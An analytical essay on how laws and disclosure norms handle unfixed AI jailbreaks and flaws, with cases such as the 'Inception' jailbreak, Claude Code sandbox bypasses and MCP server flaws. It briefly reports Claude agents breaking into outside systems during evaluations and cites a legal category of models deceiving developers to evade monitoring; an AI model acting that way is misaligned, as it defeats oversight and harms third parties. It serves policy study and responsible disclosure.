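What the law requires depends partly on how people access the chatbot. In guidance adopted in July 2026, the European Commission distinguishes software that people install from software that runs on a company's servers. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the Act covers phone apps but not web applications that people use only through a browser, unless they support a covered product.

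However, the act also covers remote processing that a product needs in order to work, if the manufacturer designed the software for it or had it designed. A chat app cannot work without the model behind it, so the developer's own app seems to bring the hosted model within the act. Hanne found her jailbreak through the website, but if the same model serves the phone app, the developer could not dismiss her report just because of where she tested it.

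Another company's app would not have the same effect, because the act leaves out cloud services designed outside the responsibility of the product's manufacturer. For example, the code editor Cursor is an installed product, but its use of Claude would not by itself make Anthropic's hosted model part of that product. The guidance is not binding, and Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the Commission may say more about the overlap with the AI Act.

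It is also unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a "vulnerability" under the act. The act defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and takes its definition of "cyber threat" from an earlier regulation, which mentions harm to people other than a system's users. Read broadly, this includes a jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon. But most of the act's detailed requirements concern unauthorised access, private data and keeping services running, so they fit a prompt injection that leaks a user's email much better than Hanne's jailbreak.

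### The AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, to report serious incidents. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), an incident counts only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to certain harms. These include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. Hanne's jailbreak has caused no such harm, so it does not count as a serious incident.

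The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks before anything goes wrong. *Recital 115*, an explanatory passage in the act, lists circumventing safety measures among the dangers developers should consider when protecting their models. This duty to mitigate risks is the strongest basis in the four laws for requiring a developer to act on Hanne's report. If her jailbreak gave reliable help with chemical weapons, a developer that ignored it could be failing to mitigate a systemic risk. The European Commission would still have to show that the developer's other safeguards, such as account bans, were inadequate. The act sets no deadline for fixing a flaw, and a narrow or harmless jailbreak would probably not create a systemic risk.

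Developers can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply with the act. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for safeguards that can withstand jailbreaking. The chapter's separate security commitments mainly concern theft of the model and unauthorised access to it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Companies that did not sign must still obey the act.

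According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the code requires signatories to look for serious incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give outsiders a clear way to report them. The shortest deadlines for a first report, as BCLP summarises them, are two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. Signatories must then send the Commission an update every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

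The code also protects independent evaluators. Signatories promise not to retaliate against those who follow certain rules, and may not block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days (about six weeks). They may delay it longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the systemic risk. Publishing a complete universal jailbreak for chemical weapons would presumably qualify, but a short statement that a flaw existed and remained unfixed might not.

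This limit is hard to reconcile with the indefinite confidentiality that OpenAI and Anthropic require in their private bounties. The companies could reply that bounty participants are not "independent external evaluators" as the code uses the term. Hanne, who found her jailbreak as an ordinary user, would have even more trouble claiming the protection.

### California and New York

Under California's SB 53, a critical safety incident is one of four things:

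- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

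A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Hanne's jailbreak might create such a risk, but the risk has not materialised. The fourth category requires no injury, but it covers a model deceiving its developer, not a user getting past its safeguards, as Hanne did. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* confirms that companies need not report a substantial danger to the public merely because it results from a catastrophic risk.

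The 24-hour limit does not fill this gap because it requires an incident. In the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, it applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk. Members of the public can also report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must review developers' reports but need not review theirs. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Even if the jailbreak later contributed to a disaster, Hanne might not learn whether the developer had told the state about her warning.

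SB 53 imposes no general duty to fix jailbreaks, but it can make a developer's own promises binding. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. If a developer's framework promised to fix universal jailbreaks within 30 days, the developer could break the law by ignoring Hanne's report. A developer that made no such promise would run less legal risk, which gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

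New York came closer to covering jailbreaks. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 counted a critical failure of a developer's technical controls as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Hanne could have argued that a reliable jailbreak for chemical weapons qualified. The version that takes effect in January 2027 largely follows California's narrower definition. Its 72-hour reporting deadline is shorter than California's, but it doesn't apply to flaws that developers need not report.

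Officials can still intervene by other means, as the US government did when it used export controls against Fable 5.

### When a company claims to be secure

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a law against unfair and deceptive business practices that long predates AI models. It has used this law against several companies that mishandled reports from people who found flaws.

In 2013, the FTC accused the phone maker HTC of selling devices with serious security holes. The FTC alleged, among other failings, that HTC had no process for receiving and handling reports from outside researchers, which delayed repairs.

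The FTC's 2014 complaint against Fandango, a cinema ticket company, concerned a security report that the company mishandled. In December 2012 a researcher used Fandango's customer service form to warn that its iPhone app did not check whether it was connected to the real server. An attacker on the same wireless network could have intercepted customers' card details. Because the message contained the word "password", Fandango's system treated it as a password reset request, replied with instructions and marked it "resolved". According to the complaint, Fandango fixed the app only after FTC staff contacted the company.

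ASUS advertised its routers as protection against hackers. Researchers warned the company about flaws, but the FTC alleged in 2016 that ASUS was often slow to fix them and to tell customers. The company's update tool also showed some owners' software as current when a newer security update was available. Attackers got into storage devices belonging to more than 12,900 customers.

All three companies settled and agreed to run security programmes with outside assessments for 20 years. Because no court ruled on the allegations, the cases are better evidence of what the FTC considers unlawful than of what it could prove at trial. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of this law, but it can seek penalties if the company later breaks the settlement.

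### Proving that "resolved" was false

The FTC's case against Fandango rested on the app's assurances to customers that their card details were safe. The word "resolved" in an internal system had not misled any customers. Similarly, if Hanne's developer closes her report with a private email, she may have good reason to complain, but the FTC would have a weak case for deception. The claim would be much easier to challenge if the developer repeated it in a public notice, sales document or safety report.

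The FTC would then have to establish what a reasonable customer understood by "resolved". A developer that had blocked only Hanne's exact messages could say that the word referred to those messages. A hospital choosing a model for its website would more likely think it meant that the jailbreak no longer worked. The claim must also be important enough to affect customers' choices. It probably is for a company that could lose business or face lawsuits over a chatbot's answers, but this is less obvious for someone who uses the model to write emails.

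If the repair worked in March and disappeared when the developer replaced the model in June, the March announcement was true at the time. The FTC would need evidence that the developer had promised lasting protection or had kept repeating the claim after June. Hanne's dated tests, with the model version and how she accessed it, would help show when the repair stopped working. The developer's internal test results would help more, but outsiders normally cannot see them.

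The FTC does not have to prove that the developer lied. Companies need a reasonable basis for factual claims when they make them, so an announcement based on a handful of tests could be deceptive even if everyone involved believed it. Suppose the developer announces that its repair stops at least 99 per cent of attacks of this kind, and Hanne succeeds in 5 of 100 independent attempts. If the claim were true, she would have at most about a 0.3 per cent chance of succeeding that often. Her result would be strong evidence against the claim, provided her attempts were typical of the attacks the developer meant.

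The FTC can also act against unfair practices when a company has made no false statement, but it must show that the practices caused or were likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits did not outweigh it. This test suits a flaw that exposes customers' data, but Hanne's jailbreak is an awkward fit for consumer protection because it mainly endangers people who are not customers.

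SB 53 avoids part of this difficulty. It prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, whether or not the statement influences a purchase. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt, so a developer that tested its fix properly but missed a variant of the flaw should not be liable.

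### Is it safer to ignore a report?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits keeps developers silent. In support, they cite OpenAI's testimony in April 2026 in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from frontier AI. Anthropic lobbied against the bill, and OpenAI withdrew its support after a public backlash. The episode suggests that OpenAI wanted less exposure to lawsuits, but not that it had ignored any jailbreak reports for that reason.

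The opposing argument is that ignoring a report creates liability. Negligence depends on whether a company took reasonable care given what it knew or should have known. One American test, set out by Judge Learned Hand in 1947, compares the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a repair would cost $500,000 and a disaster would cause $1 billion of harm. If the developer reasonably puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is $100,000. If Hanne's report shows that the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm rises to $1 million, and skipping the repair starts to look negligent.

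Ignoring a researcher's emailed report does not undo its effect on the company's legal position, because a court may decide that a company that invites reports should read them. The HTC case suggests that the FTC would treat the lack of a working process for handling reports as a failing in itself.

European product liability law further weakens the case for staying silent about a flaw. Under a directive that member states had to put into national law by 9 December 2026, injured people can claim compensation for defective software without proving negligence, so pretending not to know about a flaw does little to protect the manufacturer. A manufacturer may be liable for failing to supply a safety update that was within its control.

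A developer has some reason to be careful about what it writes down. Replying "We have received your report" reveals almost nothing that Hanne couldn't already prove. An internal memo saying that the jailbreak is critical but the repair can wait until after the next launch would be far more damaging. Fear of lawsuits therefore explains vague replies and secret severity grades better than it explains complete silence. Regulators can reduce this fear for some records. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though this does not stop a victim from suing.

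A developer that cares only about its own costs may still find it worth the risk to ignore reports. A victim would have to show that an attacker used the jailbreak, that the model's help contributed to the harm, and that the developer was responsible despite the attacker's crime. The victim would also need to know that Hanne had reported the flaw, which is unlikely if a confidentiality agreement keeps her silent.

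## What has happened when promised fixes did not arrive?

David Kuszmar reported the "Inception" jailbreak to CERT/CC in 2025. In late 2026 he complained that it still worked on Claude after Anthropic had marked it "resolved". CERT/CC's records confirm the beginning of his story, but the rest depends on his own account.

### Kuszmar and Anthropic

| Date | Event | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|
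| 6 March 2025 | CERT/CC tells Anthropic about Inception | CERT/CC |
| 25 April 2025 | CERT/CC publishes its note and announces that various companies have changed their services | CERT/CC |
| Not public | Anthropic marks two of Kuszmar's jailbreaks "resolved" | Kuszmar |
| 14 July 2026 | Kuszmar publishes an article about his jailbreaks | The article itself |
| A few days before 19 November 2026 | Kuszmar tries Inception again and it works | Kuszmar |
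| By 5 December 2026 | Anthropic has not answered his messages | Kuszmar |

CERT/CC made the only public announcement of a fix, but it did not name the companies that had changed their services. When it last revised its note, four days after publication, it still listed Anthropic's status as "Unknown", so the announcement may not have referred to Anthropic.

In *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Kuszmar (2026) described his jailbreaks, which had worked on nearly all the major language models. He called for slower deployment, more transparency and large-scale research into the models' safety.

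*Anthropic* (2026), an article on the Greek news site iGuRu.gr, makes the later accusation. It reports that the researcher behind the July article had found seven jailbreaks, working with people at CERT/CC. Between them, the jailbroken models gave recipes for petrol bombs, instructions for making methamphetamine and advice on building a uranium enrichment plant. Two of the seven worked on Claude, and he reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". Shortly before the company's stock-market listing, he tried Inception again, and the same prompts still worked on Claude.

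Anthropic listed on 19 November, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. That was 623 days after CERT/CC's warning, almost seven times the 90 days that Project Zero allows a software vendor. Anthropic has apparently not publicly replied to Kuszmar, and nobody else has confirmed the retest, the "resolved" message or the unanswered emails.

Kuszmar also connects Anthropic's silence with break-ins by Claude agents into outside systems. Anthropic discovered those break-ins, at three organisations, when it reviewed 141,000 of its own evaluation runs. No jailbreaker had requested them, so they are not evidence of whether Anthropic fixed Inception.

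### Innocent explanations

Anthropic's newest model in March 2025 was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the company has replaced its models several times since. It may have trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to resist Inception, truthfully told Kuszmar so, and then lost the fix in a later model.

Old jailbreaks can work on new models. 0DIN reports in *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* that eleven jailbreaks from its catalogue worked on Claude Fable 5 within hours of the model's release in June 2026. 0DIN calls eleven a minimum because its testing ended when Anthropic withdrew the model. The company sells AI security, so it has a commercial interest in such findings. Some of the eleven may never have reached Anthropic, in which case there was no earlier fix to lose. Still, the count makes Kuszmar's result easier to believe.

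If Anthropic fixed the flaw and then lost the fix in a later model, it did not make a false statement, but losing the fix was still a lapse. A developer that keeps the prompts from closed reports can rerun them on each new model at very little cost. According to Kuszmar, the original prompts were enough to reproduce the flaw without any changes.

Anthropic may instead have fixed only the most dangerous part of the flaw. Its constitutional classifiers target weapons of mass destruction, so Claude might refuse to discuss a uranium plant but still explain how to make a petrol bomb. Recipes for petrol bombs are easy to find elsewhere, and CERT/CC had rated each jailbreak, on its own, as low severity, so Anthropic could reasonably have decided to do no more. How serious the retest result is depends on which kind of help Claude gave.

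Kuszmar argues that even the simplest blocklist would have caught his prompts. He is probably right, since the prompts had not changed, but a blocklist would have improved his retest results far more than Claude's resistance to misuse. Attackers could have reworded the prompts, and CERT/CC's note had given them the general idea 19 months earlier. The retest is therefore better evidence of how much attention Anthropic paid to his report than of how easily an attacker could misuse the model.

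The company and the finder may also have meant different things by "resolved". A company that saw Inception as an ordinary jailbreak, as DeepSeek did, might close the report once it had passed the examples to the staff who train its next model. The finder would read "resolved" as a claim that the jailbreak no longer worked.

None of this explains why Anthropic would leave his emails unanswered. He may have sent them to the wrong one of its two reporting addresses, or the staff may have considered the matter closed. Either way, a short reply naming the version Anthropic had fixed could have settled much of the dispute.

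Kuszmar's record makes him more credible, because CERT/CC reproduced his earlier ChatGPT jailbreak and published both reports. Inception probably worked on some version of Claude in November 2026. Whether Anthropic broke a promise is much less clear, because the date and full wording of its "resolved" message are not public.

### Other complaints about Anthropic's handling of reports

Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, had nearly the opposite experience. He found two ways around the network sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The sandbox is meant to control which servers the tool's programs can contact. One flaw let an attacker send anything inside the sandbox, including passwords and source code, to any server on the internet. Lyons (2026) reports in *Even Claude agrees* that Anthropic fixed both flaws but published no advisory or CVE number. Guan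 told her it was the second time in five months that the company had silently fixed a flaw in the sandbox.

Guan got his repair, which matters more than an announcement. But Claude Code runs on users' own computers, so anyone still using an old version needed to know it was unsafe. Users who had run it on secret material also had reason to check for leaks. These were conventional security holes in installed software, so Anthropic could not have justified omitting them from the CVE catalogue with the reason OpenAI gives for omitting jailbreaks.

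A third finder published a record of the correspondence after 94 days. *Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude* includes two responses from Anthropic in full, but its subtitle calls the period "94 Days of Non-Response", so the finder evidently did not regard either response as a real answer. The public evidence covers only the correspondence, so readers can judge how Anthropic treated the report but not whether the flaw was real or serious.

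Three complaints cannot show how often Anthropic fails to deliver a fix. Finders have little reason to publicise a report that went smoothly, so complaints are overrepresented in the public record. Confidentiality agreements have the opposite effect, because they can stop participants in private bounties from disclosing a failed fix. Kuszmar was free to complain partly because he had gone through CERT/CC.

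### Dozens of flaws in software that connects to AI models

In November 2026 the security firm Alt Security announced that it had found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 as a standard way for AI assistants to open files, fetch information and operate other programs. Companies that want assistants to use their services write connecting programs called MCP servers.

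*Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) describes five of the flaws. One, in a server made by Amazon Web Services (AWS), let the researchers bypass certain authentication checks and carry out unauthorised operations in a test account. Three were in a tool that gives assistants access to software repositories, and could have exposed private code and passwords. The fifth, in an open-source platform called Ruflo, could have exposed private networks under some configurations.

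Alt Security says the makers have released fixes for the five flaws it has identified publicly. Many of the others, which it reported privately, were still unfixed. A firm that follows coordinated disclosure would normally wait for a fix before naming a flaw, so this difference does not prove that publicity led to the five fixes.

Most of the repairs are not Anthropic's to make, although the headline focuses on the company. Noa Hen, a co-founder of Alt Security, said the flaws came mainly from how developers had implemented MCP and not from the protocol itself. AWS has to repair its own server, and Ruflo's maintainers have to repair Ruflo. Anthropic handed the protocol to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025, so it can no longer change the standard on its own. The researchers reported no breach of Anthropic's systems, and Hen did not blame any one company.

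Anthropic bears some responsibility for promoting MCP, a standard that many companies adopted before they knew how to use it safely. Hen made this criticism of the industry in general, but she praised Anthropic for giving up control of MCP and teaching businesses about the risks.

Without the dates of the reports and of any promises the makers gave, it is also unclear whether the unfixed flaws are overdue. Yuval Elbar, one of the researchers, said the search took three days once they began using AI to speed it up, so some makers may have received their reports only weeks before the announcement.

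AWS, the only company whose response has a public date, confirmed its flaw on 27 October, thanked Elbar and recommended that users upgrade. Customers who did not upgrade were still exposed, as they would be with any installed software. Hen said businesses receive so many warnings that "they can't fix it all", and expects their systems to take three to five years to become reasonably resilient.

### When the developer never promises a date

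According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but set the repair dates themselves and do not guarantee to act, so a developer can leave a flaw unfixed without breaking a promise.

A developer may have good reasons for refusing to commit to a date, since it can't know in advance how long a new safeguard will take to train or how many harmless requests it will block. But software vendors also face uncertain repairs, and Project Zero's deadline applies to them whether or not they agree. FAR.AI has no comparable deadline for the developers it tests, and it might lose the access it needs if it published a flaw because a repair was taking too long. Gleave has still criticised developers in public, though he criticised most of them as a group.

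His account gives no dates or totals, so it is unclear how many of FAR.AI's findings developers did not act on. The most specific case is Barton-Cooper's own report to xAI, which received only an automated reply. More than nine months later, he and Gleave publicly described the jailbreak's effect without revealing the method. They reported no further reply from xAI, and outsiders still cannot tell whether the company fixed the flaw.

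### Deadlines for faulty patches

Software finders have dealt with incomplete repairs often enough to write rules for them. In August 2022 the Zero Day Initiative announced limits shorter than its usual 120 days for flaws that remain because an earlier patch was faulty:

- 30 days for most critical flaws, if attackers can easily get around the patch and ZDI expects them to try.
- 60 days for critical and high-severity flaws, if the patch gives some protection.
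- 90 days for less severe flaws that ZDI does not expect attackers to exploit soon.

The vendor needs less time because it has already investigated the flaw once. Its customers are also worse off than before, because they have installed an update and wrongly think they are safe.

Project Zero adopted a harsher rule in January 2020. If it finds that a fix is incomplete, it adds the details to the original report and does not set a new deadline. For example, if a vendor releases a patch on day 60 and Project Zero finds a way around it on day 75, the vendor has 15 days left. If Project Zero finds the problem after publishing the original report, the new details become public immediately.

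This gives vendors a strong reason to repair the cause of a flaw instead of blocking one example. But the vendor's mistake can also harm users, because attackers may learn how to get around the patch before a better one exists. ZDI's rule protects users by always allowing some time for a better patch, but a vendor that ships a poor patch on day 119 can gain up to 90 more days.

Incomplete patches can leave software open to further attacks. In a 2022 review, Maddie Stone of Project Zero counted 18 flaws that attackers were caught exploiting in the first half of that year before a patch existed. At least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. Four of them were variants of flaws exploited in 2021, so attackers returned within about a year. Stone concluded that more thorough patches and tests could have prevented at least half of the 18.

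Neither rule is easy to apply to jailbreaks, because an AI developer can rarely remove the cause. Under Project Zero's rule, almost every jailbreak fix would count as incomplete once someone found a rewording that worked.

### Tenable and Microsoft

In 2023 the security company Tenable had a dispute with Microsoft over a flaw Tenable had found in Power Platform, a Microsoft cloud service that businesses use to build their own applications. The flaw let an outsider reach some customers' code, and any passwords in it, without logging in. This dispute more closely resembles one over a hosted AI model, because Microsoft ran the service and customers could not install a patch themselves.

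| Date in 2023 | Days since the report | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 30 March | 0 | Tenable reports the flaw |
| 7 June | 69 | Microsoft releases its first fix |
| 10 July | 102 | Tenable tells Microsoft that the fix is incomplete |
| 2 August | 125 | Tenable's chief executive criticises Microsoft in public; Microsoft completes the fix |
| 28 September | 182 | The date Microsoft had planned for the full fix |

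Amit Yoran, then Tenable's chief executive, wrote on LinkedIn that his team had quickly found a bank's authentication secrets. He called Microsoft's conduct "grossly irresponsible, if not blatantly negligent". He complained mainly that customers did not know they were at risk and so could not decide how to respond. Tenable announced the flaw but withheld the technical details.

The companies disagreed about how much the first fix achieved. Yoran said it protected only applications that customers added afterwards. Microsoft said it had protected most customers, that only a very small number remained exposed by July, and that it had found no sign that anyone except Tenable had gained access. Microsoft also argued that a rushed fix can cause new failures.

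Microsoft released the full fix on the day Yoran's criticism appeared, 57 days ahead of its planned date. Public pressure probably helped, though Microsoft may already have been close to finishing. Tenable applied this pressure without giving attackers instructions, and customers who heard about the flaw could change exposed passwords or stop using the affected feature.

Kuszmar, like Tenable, complained after testing a hosted service whose operator had reported a fix. Tenable's case was much stronger because it published a dated record and Microsoft acknowledged both the flaw and the gap in its first repair. Microsoft also gave its own account, so outsiders could see exactly where it differed from Tenable's. They cannot make that comparison for Kuszmar's dispute until Anthropic gives its account.

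### Six Microsoft flaws published in 2026

A finder who loses patience may also publish all the flaws they found. In 2026 an independent researcher publicly disclosed six vulnerabilities in Microsoft products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call this a reminder of what happens when vendors make excessive legal threats or go back on "good-faith commitments". They do not say which of these the researcher accused Microsoft of, what Microsoft had promised or how long the researcher had waited. Their brief account also omits Microsoft's side, so it does not establish that Microsoft provoked the disclosure.

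Barton-Cooper and Gleave expect some dissatisfied finders to publish AI flaws in the same way, whether for attention, in retaliation or to force a quick repair. They see possible early signs in the reaction to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty. One commenter on Hacker News was interested in the work but thought signing a confidentiality agreement in this field was "a lot to ask". Refusing to join a bounty is much less serious than publishing a dangerous jailbreak, however, and Kuszmar did not do that either. CERT/CC had already published an outline of Inception when he complained about it.

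## What should happen when a promised fix does not arrive?

Longpre told Stanford HAI that people who find AI flaws usually either email the developer privately and hear nothing more, or shame the company on social media. He thinks neither ensures a fix. If a promised fix does not arrive, the finder has at least eight options, which differ in how much they pressure the developer and how much they endanger other people.

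### Eight responses in order of pressure

The mildest response is to test the flaw again and reopen the report. Failed repairs are common, so the finder need not assume bad faith. In 2022, 10 to 20 per cent of the flaws the Zero Day Initiative was buying came from faulty or incomplete patches, according to Duo's *Zero Day Initiative Changes Disclosure Policy for Faulty Patches*. Google Project Zero has several times found that a first patch was incomplete or introduced another flaw, and has then helped the vendor write a correct one. Retesting poses little risk to anyone except the finder, who may lose an account for repeating forbidden requests.

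The finder should ask the developer to reopen the old report instead of filing a new one. According to ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*, Project Zero adds incomplete fixes to the original report, so the record shows the flaw's real age. In November 2026, a new report would have made Kuszmar's Inception jailbreak look days old, although he was using the same prompts as before, according to iGuRu.gr.

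If the developer accepts that the flaw remains, the two sides can set a new date. This gives engineers time to fix the flaw properly but leaves the people it endangers at risk for longer. One extension is reasonable if the developer explains the delay and commits to a date. *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches* (Gorenc, 2022) bases ZDI's shorter deadlines on how severe the flaw is and how much protection the first patch gives. The same test would suit jailbreaks. If the original messages still work, the first fix achieved nothing and another 30 days is generous. If only a few rewordings work, the developer has a stronger case for more time.

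A coordinator is most useful when the developer stops replying or insists that the flaw is gone. Its staff can reproduce the flaw, contact people the finder cannot reach, and keep a dated record that both sides can rely on. Involving a coordinator is also a risk, because one more organisation then holds a working attack. A finder who has signed a bounty's confidentiality agreement may need the developer's permission to contact a coordinator.

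The finder can also tell other affected companies, and has little reason to wait for a missed date, because their users are already at risk. In MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, Longpre complains that some finders tell only one company about jailbreaks that might affect many. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that coordination centres let organisations subscribe to reports by tag. For example, Meta could receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3", and a government agency every report about cybersecurity.

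Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties because it has seen sharing increase the risk of leaks, slow down patches and lead to inconsistent decisions about whom to include. These are good reasons to keep the list of recipients short, but they count for less with jailbreaks. Another AI developer can start blocking a jailbreak on its own model, whereas a company that uses faulty software usually has to wait for the vendor's patch.

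Telling a government is a stronger step that makes sense when a flaw could contribute to mass harm and the developer is not acting. Officials can press the company without alerting attackers. They may also overreact, and users lost access to Claude Fable 5 for more than two weeks over a jailbreak whose severity is still disputed. A written report reduces that risk. ComplianceHub.Wiki's *When a Jailbreak Becomes a National-Security Event* advises companies that find jailbreaks to agree on a documented channel with each developer in advance, because informal verbal warnings can escalate out of control. FLARE-AI does not format reports for regulators, but Longpre and colleagues note that several organisations it lists as recipients can forward them to the authorities.

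If the agreed date passes without a working fix, the finder or coordinator can announce that an unfixed flaw exists, naming the developer, the product and the date of the report. Customers and journalists can then ask when the fix is coming. Willis calls Project Zero's version of this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". The team's example is a statement that someone has reported a vulnerability in Android's media server, which gives an attacker almost no help. A mistaken notice would harm the developer unfairly, so a coordinator should confirm the flaw first.

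A general description also explains what the flaw lets an attacker do, and perhaps what kind of technique exploits it. Customers who know the effect can decide whether to stop using a feature. Researchers who know the technique can look for the same weakness elsewhere, but so can attackers. The finder should therefore publish the effect once users can act on it, and normally withhold the technique until there is a fix.

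Publishing full details lets anyone check the claim and puts the most pressure on the developer, but it also gives the attack to people who could not have found it themselves. Full publication before a fix is justified only if defenders need the details to protect themselves, or if so many attackers already use the flaw that secrecy protects nobody.

### Should AI developers face the same deadline as software vendors?

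When a vendor misses Project Zero's deadline, the team publishes the full technical report. The case for publishing has three premises: publication makes the developer act, users can protect themselves once they know about the flaw, and attackers may already know about it. The table shows how well each premise holds for three kinds of AI flaw.

| Premise | Conventional flaw that leaks data | Prompt injection | Jailbreak that gives weapons information |
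|---|---|---|---|
| Publication makes the developer act | Usually | Probably, but the developer may only be able to limit the damage | Probably, but the developer may block only some versions |
| Users can protect themselves | Partly, by removing data or leaving the service | Largely, by cutting off the model's access to accounts and tools | No, because most potential victims are not users |
| Attackers may already know | Often, if the product is prominent | Often, because the basic technique is public | Possibly, but many more would learn from publication |

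The argument applies almost unchanged to data leaks. Customers can limit the harm to themselves once they know about a leak. A developer that hosts the service may need less time for a fix than a software vendor, because it can repair the service for everyone at once. Burges Salmon reports that OpenAI took one business day to fix the agent flaws that CAISI had found.

Nobody knows how to remove the cause of prompt injection, so a strict deadline for a complete fix would almost always end in publication. A finder could instead expect the developer to limit the damage by the deadline, for example by making an assistant ask its user before it sends an email. If the developer doesn't, the finder can publish which features are unsafe and how to switch them off. The finder can keep the hidden instructions used in the attack secret, since users don't need them to disconnect an account and an attacker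 could paste them into a message.

Some people who would misuse a jailbreak are already looking for one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons, explosives and attack planning, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. These reports weaken the assumption that only the finder and the developer know about a flaw, though they don't show that either group has any particular unpublished jailbreak.

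Publication might still reduce the total time attackers have to use a flaw. Suppose one attacker already has the method and the developer would take another 90 days to block it. If publication led the developer to block it in 2 days but taught the method to m more attackers, the total would be 2 × (1 + m) attacker-days instead of 90. This total is lower than 90 if m is less than 44.

This is a reasonable way to think about a data leak, where thieves can take more records every day. It works badly for weapons information, because an attacker needs to get the instructions only once and keeps them after the developer blocks the jailbreak. Publishing a working method would almost certainly increase the number of people who get the instructions, which is the number that matters. Project Zero also points out that attackers run a growing risk of detection once a flaw is public, but a developer that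 bans someone for using a published jailbreak cannot take back the instructions that person already has.

### Should a weapons jailbreak stay secret for ever?

ComplianceHub.Wiki argues that the usual rule of publishing after a repair period should be reversed for jailbreaks that give attackers dangerous capabilities. The strongest case for this is that a single use could contribute to many deaths, and knowing about the jailbreak would not help the potential victims protect themselves.

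Fixing a flaw doesn't make the method of exploiting it safe to publish, because the method may still work on other companies' models, on downloaded copies of the unfixed model or on the developer's next release.

Even a notice without technical details could help an attacker. Searching for a universal jailbreak can take many hours and may fail. An attacker who learns that someone has succeeded has more reason to keep trying and knows which model to try. If coordinators published such notices regularly, attackers could also see which developers were slowest to repair their safeguards.

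All this justifies keeping the method secret, for ever if necessary. But a coordinator could still announce that a finder reported a serious safeguard flaw in a named model on 1 March and that it could still be exploited on 1 June, without identifying the kind of weapon or technique. Customers and officials would learn how long the developer had left the flaw open, and most attackers would gain little, since UKTN has already reported that AISI broke every system it had tested.

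Keeping the delay secret can also prolong the danger. If nobody outside the company knows that a fix is late, the developer has less reason to hurry, and someone else may find the same jailbreak in the meantime.

The case for a public notice is weaker when skilled testers have repeatedly failed to break a model, because attackers would learn from the notice that a jailbreak exists when they had not expected one. A coordinator could inform governments at the deadline and delay the public notice, or publish only the number of overdue reports across all developers. Either choice would put less pressure on the company than an immediate public notice. For an open-weight model, a notice can at best lead the company to improve the next version.

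### What developers could promise about repairs

Developers could reduce these disputes by making commitments before a report arrives. The table lists six such commitments, with the closest existing proposal or practice for each.

| Commitment | Closest proposal or practice | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|
| A dated repair target | Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a limited embargo; Gorenc sets out ZDI's limits for failed patches | Give the flaw a low grade to get more time, or release a narrow block on the last day |
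| A definition of "resolved" | Cattell and colleagues want precise measures of how well a system works | Choose easy tests, or declare the flaw out of scope |
| Retests on each new model | Cattell and colleagues propose keeping the examples and repeating the tests | Train the model to refuse those examples but not their variants |
| Notice when a repair is lost | Stanford HAI describes a public record of flaws and repair efforts, which could include such notices | Treat the returning flaw as a new one |
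| Independent verification | Cattell and colleagues propose a panel for disputed reports | Choose a friendly tester, or give the tester little access |
| Published repair times | Barton-Cooper and Gleave want figures for each model; Google Project Zero publishes them for its reports | Leave unfinished repairs out of the average |

A repair target can make matters worse if the developer doesn't also define "resolved". Engineers who have to close a report by Friday can meet the target by blocking only the exact messages the finder used. Software vendors facing deadlines have released what TechTarget calls "placebo" patches, which don't properly repair the flaw.

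Some flaws will not be fixed soon. Cattell and colleagues want each system's documentation to list these flaws and to separate those that nobody can fix from those that may take years. Finders would then get fewer promises that the developer cannot keep. But the list is for known problems that the developer cannot or does not intend to resolve within a year, so a company could use it to avoid difficult repairs. Cattell's team would widen the scope to include any use of a general-purpose model that becomes common enough. That would not help with a weapons jailbreak, because very few people use a model to make weapons.

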